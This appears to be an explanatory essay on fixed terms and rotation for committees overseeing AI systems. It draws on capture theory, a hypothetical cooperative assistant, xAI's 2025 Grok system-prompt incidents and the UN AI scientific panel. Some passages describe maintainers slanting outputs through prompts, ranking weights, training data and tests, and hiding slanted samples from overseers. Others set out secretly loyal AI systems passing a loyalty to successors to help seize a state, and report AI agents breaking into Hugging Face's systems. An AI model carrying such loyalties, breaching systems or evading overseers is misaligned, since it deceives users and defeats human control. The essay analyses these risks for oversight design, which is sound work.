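# Fixed Terms and Rotation for Committees That Oversee AI Systems

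## What term and rotation rules are meant to prevent

Term and rotation rules limit how long one person may hold an office. Many courts, central banks and company boards have such rules, and people who design oversight for artificial intelligence have begun to borrow them. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes committees that could veto military uses of AI research. Members would serve fixed terms of two or three years, with a limit of two terms each, and would be replaced at different times. People who stay in an office for many years, or who badly want to stay, acquire loyalties and obligations that can lead them to use the office for someone's private benefit. Requiring everyone to leave on a known date is meant to prevent any group from becoming entrenched.

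A group entrenched in control of an AI system could influence what many people read. An assistant that summarises documents, or a feed that ranks posts, determines what readers see first and what they never see. Whoever controls the instructions, data or code behind these systems can change what they produce, often without readers noticing.

### A cooperative and its assistant

Suppose a consumer cooperative has 300,000 members, who vote each year on several dozen proposals, such as a merger with a neighbouring cooperative, new pay rules for managers, or the sale of a warehouse. The full texts run to thousands of pages, and most members read only the summaries written by an AI assistant. The cooperative's elected board appoints a committee of nine to supervise the assistant, and six engineers keep it running.

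On this platform and any other, members are the people the organisation serves, who see what its AI system selects, ranks, summarises or answers. The nine people on the committee are overseers. The six engineers are maintainers because they can change the system. The board is the appointing power because it chooses, reappoints or removes overseers.

"What members see" can refer to what the assistant shows the cooperative's 300,000 members, or to the evidence that reaches the nine members of the oversight committee, such as complaint logs, test results and a sample of last month's summaries. A maintainer can exercise information control, the power to decide which evidence, options or content other people see, over either group. For example, a maintainer could instruct the assistant to play down job losses in its summary of the merger for the cooperative's members. A maintainer who then picks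 fifty harmless summaries for the committee's quarterly review hides the slanted one from the overseers, who could have corrected it.

A fixed term is a set period of office that ends on a known date. It is non-renewable if the same person cannot be reappointed afterwards. A term limit caps total or consecutive service and may allow several terms. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has three-year terms renewable twice, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). A member could therefore serve for nine years but would depend on reappointment twice, whereas a single nine-year term would allow the same length of service without reappointment. Single-term limits are rare among central banks. Of the 64 that answered the question in a 2025 survey, half set no limit on a governor's terms, 42.2% allowed two terms and only three banks allowed just one,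 as Central Banking's *Governors serve unlimited terms in half of central banks* reports.

Rotation is the planned replacement or reassignment of office-holders, regardless of their performance. Staggered terms end on different dates, so only part of a body changes at once.

All these rules are meant to prevent capture, in which a body comes to serve the interests of a group that it should supervise or be independent of. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more narrowly for government regulation, as regulation repeatedly moving away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's through the industry's own intent and action. They add that labour unions or activists could do the same. They say a claim of capture needs an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, a shift in policy away from it, and deliberate action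 by the interested group that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. By this standard, someone who claimed that managers had captured the cooperative's summaries would have to say what a fair summary contains, show that the summaries had moved away from it, and show that the managers had worked to bring this about.

The wider definition doesn't require intent, because overseers can drift toward the maintainers' outlook without anyone planning it. Carpenter and Moss's other distinction, between weak and strong capture, applies unchanged. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from the regulation, but less than it should. For example, a slightly slanted assistant may still serve members better than thousands of unread pages. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement.

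### The routes that rotation should close

An overseer who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Alexander Hamilton made this point about judges in Federalist 78, which the Cato Institute's *Why Supreme Court Term Limits Wouldn't Sacrifice Judicial Independence* quotes. He argued that periodic reappointment would bring a "danger of an improper complaisance" toward the branch that appoints, so he wanted life tenure. A long non-renewable term removes the same temptation and still guarantees a departure. The Bank for International Settlements' *Political framework and legal status* includes among its design questions how to write central bank officials' contracts so that nobody can use threats of non-renewal for improper influence. In the cooperative, nobody would even need to make a threat. If the board backs the merger and three overseers come up for renewal in the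 spring, they can work out for themselves that a critical report in February might hurt their chances.

Members who cannot be reappointed may still hope for other rewards, such as a job at a company they oversee. Carpenter and Moss describe a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in this case but far from proven. Shorter terms would send more people onto the job market, so rules about later employment matter more for a committee that rotates quickly.

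Long personal relationships are another route to capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the older such a commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records only what one man with a stake in the matter expected. More recently, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes regulators who rotate staff to prevent "cognitive capture", in which overseers take on the assumptions and blind spots of the people they regulate. It recommends similar rotation for AI agents that monitor other AI agents.

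Familiarity can also support an outright bargain. Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* models this with three parties: an agent who does some work, a principal who pays for it, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The agent knows whether the job is easy or hard, but the principal does not. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, and can hide it but not forge it. When the job is easy, the agent gains by keeping the principal uninformed, because the pay allows for a hard one. The agent can offer the supervisor a share of that gain to report finding nothing. To prevent the deal, the principal must pay the supervisor at least as much for revealing the proof as the agent would offer for hiding it. Supervision therefore costs more than it would if the supervisor could not be bribed.

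In the cooperative, the members are the principal, the committee is the supervisor and the maintainers are the agent. The proof might be a log entry showing who told the assistant to play down job losses. The reward could be invitations, flattering references or an easy working life instead of money.

Tirole's model assumes that the two sides keep their bargain. In practice, nobody can go to court to enforce a promise to hide a log entry, so the parties have to rely on trust and the prospect of future favours, both of which rotation weakens. An overseer with four months left has little time to collect favours, and a newcomer has given the maintainers no reason to trust him with a secret. But someone about to leave for good also has less to fear from dismissal, so a known end date makes a single large favour in the last months more tempting.

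Incumbents can stay in place without any bargain if they hold knowledge that nobody else has. *Oligarchy*, a selection from Robert Michels's 1911 book on political parties, describes how this happened in the socialist parties and trade unions of his day. Some early English unions appointed delegates in rotation from the whole membership, or drew them by lot. Italian farm workers opened all their accounts to every member, partly so that anyone could learn bookkeeping and take over the leadership. These practices lapsed as the work grew more complicated. Ordinary members had to settle for "summary reports" and an occasional committee of inquiry, while officials became secure in their posts because nobody could replace them at short notice. Officials could often silence critics by threatening to resign at the right moment.

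Michels called the result a sociological law, but a set of chosen examples cannot support so broad a claim. Still, his account gives reason to doubt that rotation will break up private knowledge. The unions abandoned rotation because the work had come to require that knowledge.

### Formal authority and real authority

Economists have made Michels's point more precisely. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A superior who knows little about a proposal can overrule a subordinate but will usually not do so, for fear of picking something worse.

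Their model has a principal and an agent who must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at the outset. Some of the projects would be very harmful, so choosing blind is a bad idea. With some effort the principal learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the agent has the information, he recommends his favourite, and she accepts it. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two want the same things. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is

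E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

and the agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cooperative's maintainers understand the effects of a proposed change to the assistant nine times in ten, and the overseers one time in five. The maintainers in effect decide whenever they understand a change and the overseers don't, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, even though the committee can refuse any change. If the overseers understood three changes in five, the maintainers' share would drop to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, it would drop a little further, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding things out. They regard that loss of initiative as the drawback of control.

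Several ordinary circumstances shift authority from a principal to her agent. A principal with too many matters to decide cannot study each one. Urgency can also leave too little time for study. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report, and a committee that receives a change request on Thursday for a Friday launch is in the same position. Dividing authority among several principals can also shift it to the agent, especially if they must all agree before intervening. And if the two sides want sufficiently different things, the agent may tell a principal less when she has formal authority, for fear of how she would use the information. Overseers could then miss evidence in the very disputes where they need it.

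If rotation replaces committee members with newcomers who understand less, each departure lowers E and increases the maintainers' real authority, even though the rules haven't changed.

### The routes that stay open

Rotating only the overseers therefore leaves the permanent staff in place and may give them more influence. In the cooperative, the same six engineers could brief every new overseer, draft the agenda and choose the samples for review. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends separating oversight from operation, so that the team that tunes AI agents for performance does not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. The committee could apply that principle by hiring its own analysts. These analysts would also become permanent staff with private knowledge, but they would not be reporting on their own work.

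Rotating the maintainers as well would help keep individuals from becoming entrenched, but the system would still contain the changes they made. For example, an engineer might add an instruction in the committee's third year telling the assistant to treat the managers' cost estimates as authoritative. By the twelfth year, everyone who knew about the instruction might have left, but it would still shape every summary. The current overseers would never have seen the assistant without it, so the output would look normal to them. A newcomer might question the output, but only with access to a record of earlier versions. If the slant came from training data, there may be no instruction to find. The slant's survival also wouldn't show that anyone was defending it. Carpenter and Moss make a similar point about laws, which can persist because of capture, but also because of inertia or broad public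 support.

Every expired term creates a vacancy, and whoever appoints the replacement may control the committee without sitting on it. Michels found an example in the German Socialist Party, where in many places the leaders nominated one another in turn as delegates to party congresses, so the same group kept control even as the delegates changed.

Broader evidence comes from central banks, which many countries have reformed since the 1980s to make them more independent. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examined governors' appointments over that period using biographical data, press coverage and expert opinion. Political motives became more common in the appointments, particularly after laws intended to shield governors from interference, and politically motivated appointments were associated with less independence in practice. Politicians who could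 no longer instruct a governor may have taken more care to choose one who would not need instructing, though the association does not establish that motive. The finding is still a reason not to judge a body's independence by its rules on tenure alone.

### How fast a committee can change hands

Staggering is the usual answer to the power of appointment, and simple arithmetic gives its strength. Let a committee have n seats, with n odd, and let terms last T years with their end dates evenly spread. Then n/T seats open each year. A majority needs (n + 1)/2 seats. If n/T is a whole number, an appointing power that starts with no allies on the committee gains a majority after

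T(n + 1)/(2n) annual rounds, rounded up.

A majority of the cooperative's nine seats is five. With staggered nine-year terms, one seat opens each year, so the board needs five rounds to fill a majority. With staggered three-year terms, three seats open each year, so it needs two rounds. If all nine terms expire together, it needs only one round, however long the terms are.

Most large American corporations used the three-year version until recently, according to a text on Open Casebook. They put only a third of their directors up for election each year, so a hostile buyer had to win at two successive annual meetings. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, studied hostile bids from 1996 to 2000 and found no bidder who had won at the ballot box against what they call an effective staggered board. Delay alone can evidently be a strong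 defence, but it also protects whoever is already inside. If the managers had captured five of the cooperative's overseers, a reforming board would need up to five rounds to win the committee back.

The delay needed depends on how long whoever makes the appointments stays in office. The best-known proposal for the US Supreme Court, which also has nine seats, would set staggered 18-year terms with a vacancy every two years, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court term limits have 'considerable, bipartisan support,' SCOTUS commission says*. Each president would then choose two justices per four-year term, compared with three if justices served 12 years, as a Washington Post report on Election Law Blog notes. A two-term president would therefore choose four justices under 18-year terms, one short of a majority, but six under 12-year terms. In the cooperative, a board elected for four years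 would fill four of the nine seats under nine-year terms, and would reach a majority only if it were re-elected and filled a fifth.

Term length also affects how much the committee knows. Suppose a newcomer needs L years to learn to question specialists effectively. If terms last T years, with T longer than L, and are evenly staggered, the share of experienced members is (T − L)/T. The US congressional intelligence committees provide some evidence about how long L is in practice. If L is two years, to take an illustrative figure, 7/9 of the committee is experienced under nine-year terms, but only 1/3 under three-year terms.

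| Terms on a nine-seat committee | Seats that open | Rounds to a majority | Experienced overseers if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine years, staggered | 1 each year | 5 | 7 of 9 |
| Three years, staggered | 3 each year | 2 | 3 of 9 |
| Three years, all ending together | 9 every third year | 1 | none for two years, then 9 of 9 |

The long term does better on both counts, contrary to what the case for rotation would suggest. Short terms limit friendships and private knowledge, but they let the board gain control of the committee sooner and leave most overseers dependent on the maintainers' explanations. Allowing renewal would add experience but leave the board's influence in place. If every overseer on a three-year term served a second one, tenure would be six years and the experienced share would rise to 4/6, or six of the nine. The board would still decide on three seats every year, however,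 and half the committee at any time would be hoping to be reappointed.

The formulas assume that members are replaced on schedule and that none leave early. They also assume that one appointing power fills every seat, that its appointees vote as it wishes, and that newcomers have no relevant experience. Real committees often don't meet these assumptions. *How to design an AI ethics board* recounts that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. If Axon had refilled those seats, it would have chosen a majority of the board in one round, whatever the schedule of terms. Dismissing members has the same effect, and Central Banking found that most of the governors in its survey could lose their posts before their terms ended.

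The number of seats also has to stay fixed. A US presidential commission on the Supreme Court warned, in a passage that appears in the Washington Free Beacon's *Biden Judicial Commission Rejects Court Packing, Term Limits*, that staggered terms would largely fail to equalise presidents' appointments if Congress could change the size of the Court. A cooperative board with four friendly overseers out of nine could add two seats, fill both with allies, and have a majority of six out of eleven before any term ended.

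## How a few people changed what Grok told its users

Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions in its own app and replies publicly to posts on the social network X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now*. Three times in 2025, changes to Grok's instructions altered its political answers so noticeably that xAI had to explain what had happened. These incidents are among the clearest examples of how maintainers can change what an AI system shows people.

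These instructions are the system prompt, which the company puts before every conversation to tell the model what role to play and what rules to follow. Editing it takes minutes and requires no retraining.

### February 2025: a line about Musk and Trump

In February several X users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had added it without asking anyone at the company (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that Musk had played no part.

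Users could find the line because xAI did not hide the prompt. The company removed the line after they complained, and reports describe the episode as brief without giving its exact length. Babuschkin said that the system was working as it should and that he was glad the prompts were open. Outsiders did catch the change quickly, but one employee, apparently a recent arrival, had altered Grok's answers about the company's owner and the US president without needing anyone's approval.

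### May 2025: an "unauthorized modification"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began adding comments about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that the change broke company policy and that whoever made it had bypassed its code review.

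xAI did not name the person. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* prints what may be the added text, which told Grok to accept the genocide claim as real and to reflect it even in answers to unrelated questions. That wording came from Grok itself, though, and the group warns that the chatbot may have made it up.

X users were again the first to notice, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies continued for several hours. Grok later questioned the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the same modification.

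The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

### July 2025: official edits and forgotten instructions

The July changes began with complaints from xAI's owner, Elon Musk. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it described right-wing violence in the United States as deadlier than left-wing violence, and he promised to fix it. On 6 or 7 July (accounts differ), xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of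 a rightward tilt*, noted that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes himself.

At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a separate update to the surrounding code went live. xAI said the update accidentally restored instructions that the company had retired. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to KEYT, a Californian television station, and another told it to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account. The company then removed the old code and promised to publish the new prompt.

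xAI also withdrew the official "politically incorrect" line for a few days, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much each set of instructions contributed. On 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed such answers.

The New York Times measured the effect of the official edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok under xAI's successive prompts (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, so the prompt probably caused most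 of the slant.

Some edits followed Musk's wishes closely. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The radio station WUSF (2025) reported that the answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

### What became of the promises

xAI did publish its prompts, but the published record soon proved incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the sentence about offending the politically correct, which xAI blamed for the July replies, did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged it to make the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

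The public record of Grok's prompts has been of some use since. In mid-July xAI admitted that Grok 4, its new model, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said before giving an opinion. Willison (2025) could link to the published edit meant to stop this, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis. But by late May 2026 nobody had changed the repository for about six months, according to *grok-prompts* on the tracking site SourcePulse. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI left its live prompts alone for that long or stopped updating the public copy.

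There is less evidence about the other two promises. xAI never publicly specified its new review checks, as far as the record shows. It also promised a round-the-clock monitoring team to respond faster, but less than eight weeks later, the July replies continued for 16 hours. Either the team did not yet exist, or it lacked the authority or attention to stop a very conspicuous failure.

In March 2026 X investigated racist posts that users had prompted Grok to write, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). In August users got Grok to post offensive messages by putting text in their own profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* describes how xAI disabled a feature of its coding tool and released the tool's code after users discovered that the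 tool could upload whole directories of their files, including passwords. As in May 2025, xAI opened its work to inspection only after users had found the problem.

### Where a system's output can be shaped

The system prompt is the easiest place to change an AI system's output and the easiest to inspect. Other methods of changing the output require more people or more time, but they leave less for an overseer to read.

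| Where | People needed | Visibility | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One, unless software enforces review | High if the live text is public | Until someone edits it |
| Retrieval sources | One maintainer, or outsiders who write the sources | Partial, through citations and search records | While the system keeps using the source |
| Ranking weights | One person or a small team | Low, since readers see only the final order | Until someone resets them |
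| Training data and human ratings | Usually several teams | Very low | Until retraining, and sometimes longer |
| Tests of good behaviour | The few who write or choose them | Low unless published | Through every version that must pass them |

Retrieval sources are the documents, posts and web pages that a system looks up before answering. A maintainer can add or block a source, but the people who write the sources also influence the answers. When Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, his posts could shape its answers without anyone at xAI editing anything. Grok also searched the web when asked for its surname, found a popular meme about the July episode and answered "MechaHitler". The users who exploited their profiles in August 2026 had no access to xAI's systems. Rules about who holds office at a company don't stop any of these people from influencing its system.

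Ranking weights are numbers that set how much each feature of an item counts when a system decides what to show first. Suppose the cooperative's assistant scores background documents on the merger by relevance and by the authority of their source, each from 0 to 1. The managers' report gets 0.6 for relevance and 0.9 for authority, and a critical letter from warehouse staff gets 0.8 and 0.4. If authority has a weight of w and relevance has the rest, the scores are

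managers' report: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

staff letter: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

With w at 0.2, the letter ranks above the managers' report, by 0.72 to 0.66. Raising w past about 0.29 reverses the order, and at 0.5 the report leads by 0.75 to 0.60. One engineer could make that edit and give a respectable reason for it, and members would see only a list with the report on top. To detect the change, overseers would need the old and new weights, or the results of outside audits that compare what the system shows under each.

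Training changes the model itself. *Make The Prompt Public* explains that the company writes down the values it wants in a document often called a model spec. Researchers and AI systems turn this document into thousands of questions with good and bad answers, then train the model on them for weeks or months. People also rate answers, and the guidelines they follow can steer thousands of ratings at once. The AI Futures Project argues that the crudest manipulation has gone through prompts because training is too slow to suit an impulsive executive. A company with a careful long-term plan could use training to slant the model more subtly, and publishing the prompt would not reveal the slant.

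Prompts also can't easily undo what a model learned in training. On 12 July 2025 Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes the post. Musk had a motive to blame the underlying model, since he was promoting its replacement, but his claim fits the Times's finding that a third of answers moved in the opposite direction from the one he wanted.

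A model can also develop a slant that nobody chose. In an October 2026 study by the research studio Convovo, Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers about US midterm races, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the researchers used the interface for software developers and demanded a single name. Both companies' consumer apps declined to answer the same question, so an overseer who tried only the apps would have missed the slant. Forcing a choice may exaggerate a mild preference, and the result doesn't show whether anyone at either company intended it.

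Tests of good behaviour determine which of these slants count as faults. Before releasing a new version, a company runs it through a set of questions and compares the answers with a standard that somebody wrote. If the cooperative's test gives higher scores to summaries that match the managers' own account, engineers will adjust each new version until its summaries do, even if those engineers joined long after the test's author left. The test shapes the summaries that the cooperative's members read, and its results go to the oversight committee as evidence that those summaries are fair, so a few people could mislead both groups by writing one test.

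### Loyalties that pass from one system to the next

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the strongest argument that replacing people does not remove what they built into an AI system. It covers a much graver problem than a slanted chatbot: how a small group could use very advanced AI to seize control of a state. One way is to give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve an institution while working for one person or group.

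The argument depends on AI systems helping to build their successors. An executive arranges for one generation of systems to be secretly loyal, and the company uses those systems to develop the next generation. They pass the loyalty on, which is easier than creating it because the systems that might have detected and opposed it already share it. Loyal systems could eventually reach governments and armies without any human there knowing. The next system would still inherit the loyalty even if the company replaced its whole staff, including the people who started the process and those who failed to notice it.

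In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that AI deception was basic and easy to discover, and that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult. They expected this to change as AI took over more of the development work and fewer humans watched it. They also expected detection methods to improve, but thought auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing, or too little access. They cite an experiment in which teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

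The argument therefore describes something that could happen, but there is no known case of it. To detect a loyalty built into a system years earlier, a new overseer would need old training data, code histories and copies of earlier models, which the company would have to have kept.

Davidson and colleagues recommend controls that don't depend on how long anyone has served. Different teams would handle different stages of development, so that nobody could influence all of them, and several people would review all the code. Each finished model would get a digital fingerprint, a short string computed from its contents. People would store the fingerprint in several places and regularly check for tampering. The researchers consider senior executives the most serious threat, so these controls would have to apply to them too.

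### What rotation would have changed

Rotating xAI's maintainers would probably not have prevented the February change. Babuschkin attributed it to an employee who was too new to know how the company worked, and rotation would have brought in more such people. Rotation also regularly gives newcomers access, so an infiltrator would have more chances to get it.

The person behind the May change made the edit in one night, so it hardly matters how long they had worked at xAI, which nobody outside the company knows. Term limits counter influence that builds up over years, but someone with access to a prompt has full influence on their first day.

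Rotation could have done even less about July, because Musk owned the company and had no term that could end. xAI has since had something close to an unplanned test of replacing the staff around him. After a series of departures, he wrote in March 2026 that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports. X investigated Grok's racist posts that same month. The coincidence is weak evidence about rotation, since rebuilding a company disrupts it in many ways, but the turnover left Musk in charge.

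A rotating committee that met every quarter would have been too slow to respond to the May and July episodes. The worst of them was over in hours, and it was users who found them. Rotation might have been more useful against the gradual change in Grok's answers between May and July, which long-serving overseers could have come to accept. But to notice that change, new members would have needed a record of earlier versions, like the old prompts that the Times used.

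### Published prompts, change logs and second-person approval

A published prompt lets outsiders discover a change after it takes effect. This worked in February, when the readers included people with strong reasons to object to the new line. It failed in July because the text on GitHub omitted some of what Grok received. Publication helps only if the public text matches everything the model currently receives, including anything that other code adds. The AI Futures Project would leave enforcement to ordinary corporate law and whistleblowers, since regulators and investors punish a lie more harshly than silence.

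A change log records what changed, when, who wrote the change and who approved it. A complete log would have shown who made the May edit, which xAI has never said publicly. It would also let the cooperative's later overseers find an instruction that an engineer had added years before. The log has to be automatic, because someone making an improper change shouldn't be trusted to record it.

Approval by a second person is the only one of these measures that can stop a change before users see it. In February, a colleague would probably have questioned an instruction to ignore criticism of the owner. xAI already had a review process in May, but someone got around it, so the software itself must block any edit that a second person hasn't approved. The two people can still conspire, as Davidson and colleagues point out, or they may both be following orders from the same boss.

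A reviewer whom Musk could dismiss would have had little reason to refuse a line that Musk evidently wanted in the official July edits. A fixed term could help here if the reviewer were also protected from removal and could not be reappointed. The reviewer could then refuse the owner's edit and keep the job, and the refusal would block the edit if the company could not deploy a prompt without the reviewer's signature.

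## The UN scientific panel and other AI oversight bodies

None of six prominent AI oversight bodies is known to give its members both non-renewable terms and protection from dismissal. The newest global body among the six is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews AI research for governments.

The UN scientific panel influences governments through its reports, but it does not supervise any particular AI system and cannot give companies orders. Officials in a country with few AI specialists may learn about the technology largely from the panel's summaries. Whoever chooses its experts or drafts its reports therefore has some control over the information governments receive.

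### What resolution 79/325 provides

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, created the panel on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments or employers. The Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two experts may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so once appointed.

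The resolution does not mention reappointment, staggered terms, removal or how to fill a vacancy. All the first terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Assembly approved the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained and objected to the expert Russia nominated, citing his links to Russian state institutions. It could not vote against him alone because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. The list had only as many names as seats, which left most of the choice to the Secretary-General.

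At the same meeting, the Assembly filled just two seats on the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits the UN system, for five-year terms. Filling a few seats at a time is therefore familiar at the UN, and the Assembly could have arranged this for the panel by giving some of the first experts shorter terms.

Governments could also close or redesign the panel more than a year before the first three-year terms end. The resolution's last clause allows the Assembly to decide, during a review of the UN's digital policy, whether to continue the panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* dates that review to 2027. Experts who want the panel to survive therefore have a reason to keep governments satisfied, even if they don't want a second term.

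### The appointment committee that governments dropped

Governments considered several ways to choose the experts. The first draft, from March 2025, proposed a 20-person expert committee, named by the Secretary-General, to oversee all the panel's work, and a 40-person advisory committee elected by the Assembly (CADE, *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, 2025). The May draft replaced this plan with a single panel of 40, chosen by an Independent Appointment Committee. Governments would have nominated and elected ten members of that committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed another ten (CADE, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, 2025).

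If governments and the Secretary-General had each appointed half of the committee, neither side could have chosen a majority of the panel alone, as long as each side's appointees stayed loyal. But the committee might have deadlocked, or the two sides might have agreed to accept each other's favourites.

The committee no longer appeared in the UN General Assembly's third revised draft (2025), which introduced the Secretary-General's list. That draft capped the number of experts by nationality and required the Secretary-General to consider nominations from governments and others. The UN General Assembly's fourth revised draft replaced the nationality cap with one based on affiliation and left out the nominations. The final text has both caps and mentions nominations from governments only. The term stayed at three years throughout, and neither the third nor the fourth draft covered staggering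 or reappointment.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains some of this history in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts and guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. He writes that the two sides could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The silence on reappointment may also result from that compromise, although he does not discuss it.

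One outside proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), recommended two-year renewable terms for the experts. A council of 40 governments would have approved the list of experts and could have changed the wording of their annual report by a two-thirds vote. Experts seeking renewal would have needed the council's approval every two years.

The proposal was stricter about industry, however, and would have excluded anyone who currently worked for a company or government or received substantial consulting pay from one. The resolution requires only disclosure, and Oweke counts four of the 40 experts as having their primary jobs at large US technology companies.

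### The panel's work so far

The experts first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to the panel's preliminary report, released in July, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online in three months (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). They found that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. They also counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence about how well these work. The panel may examine that question in a later brief.

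In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief on a single subject, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief was released unedited, in time for world leaders' annual gathering in New York. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident was no guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. Its next annual report is due for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

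Three years is enough time for several such reports, but the panel had to work out its methods while writing the first. Assemblies of governments set the procedures for the intergovernmental panels on climate change and biodiversity. Oweke points out that the AI panel's elected leaders must both write and administer their own rules. When the Assembly appointed the experts, Britain urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

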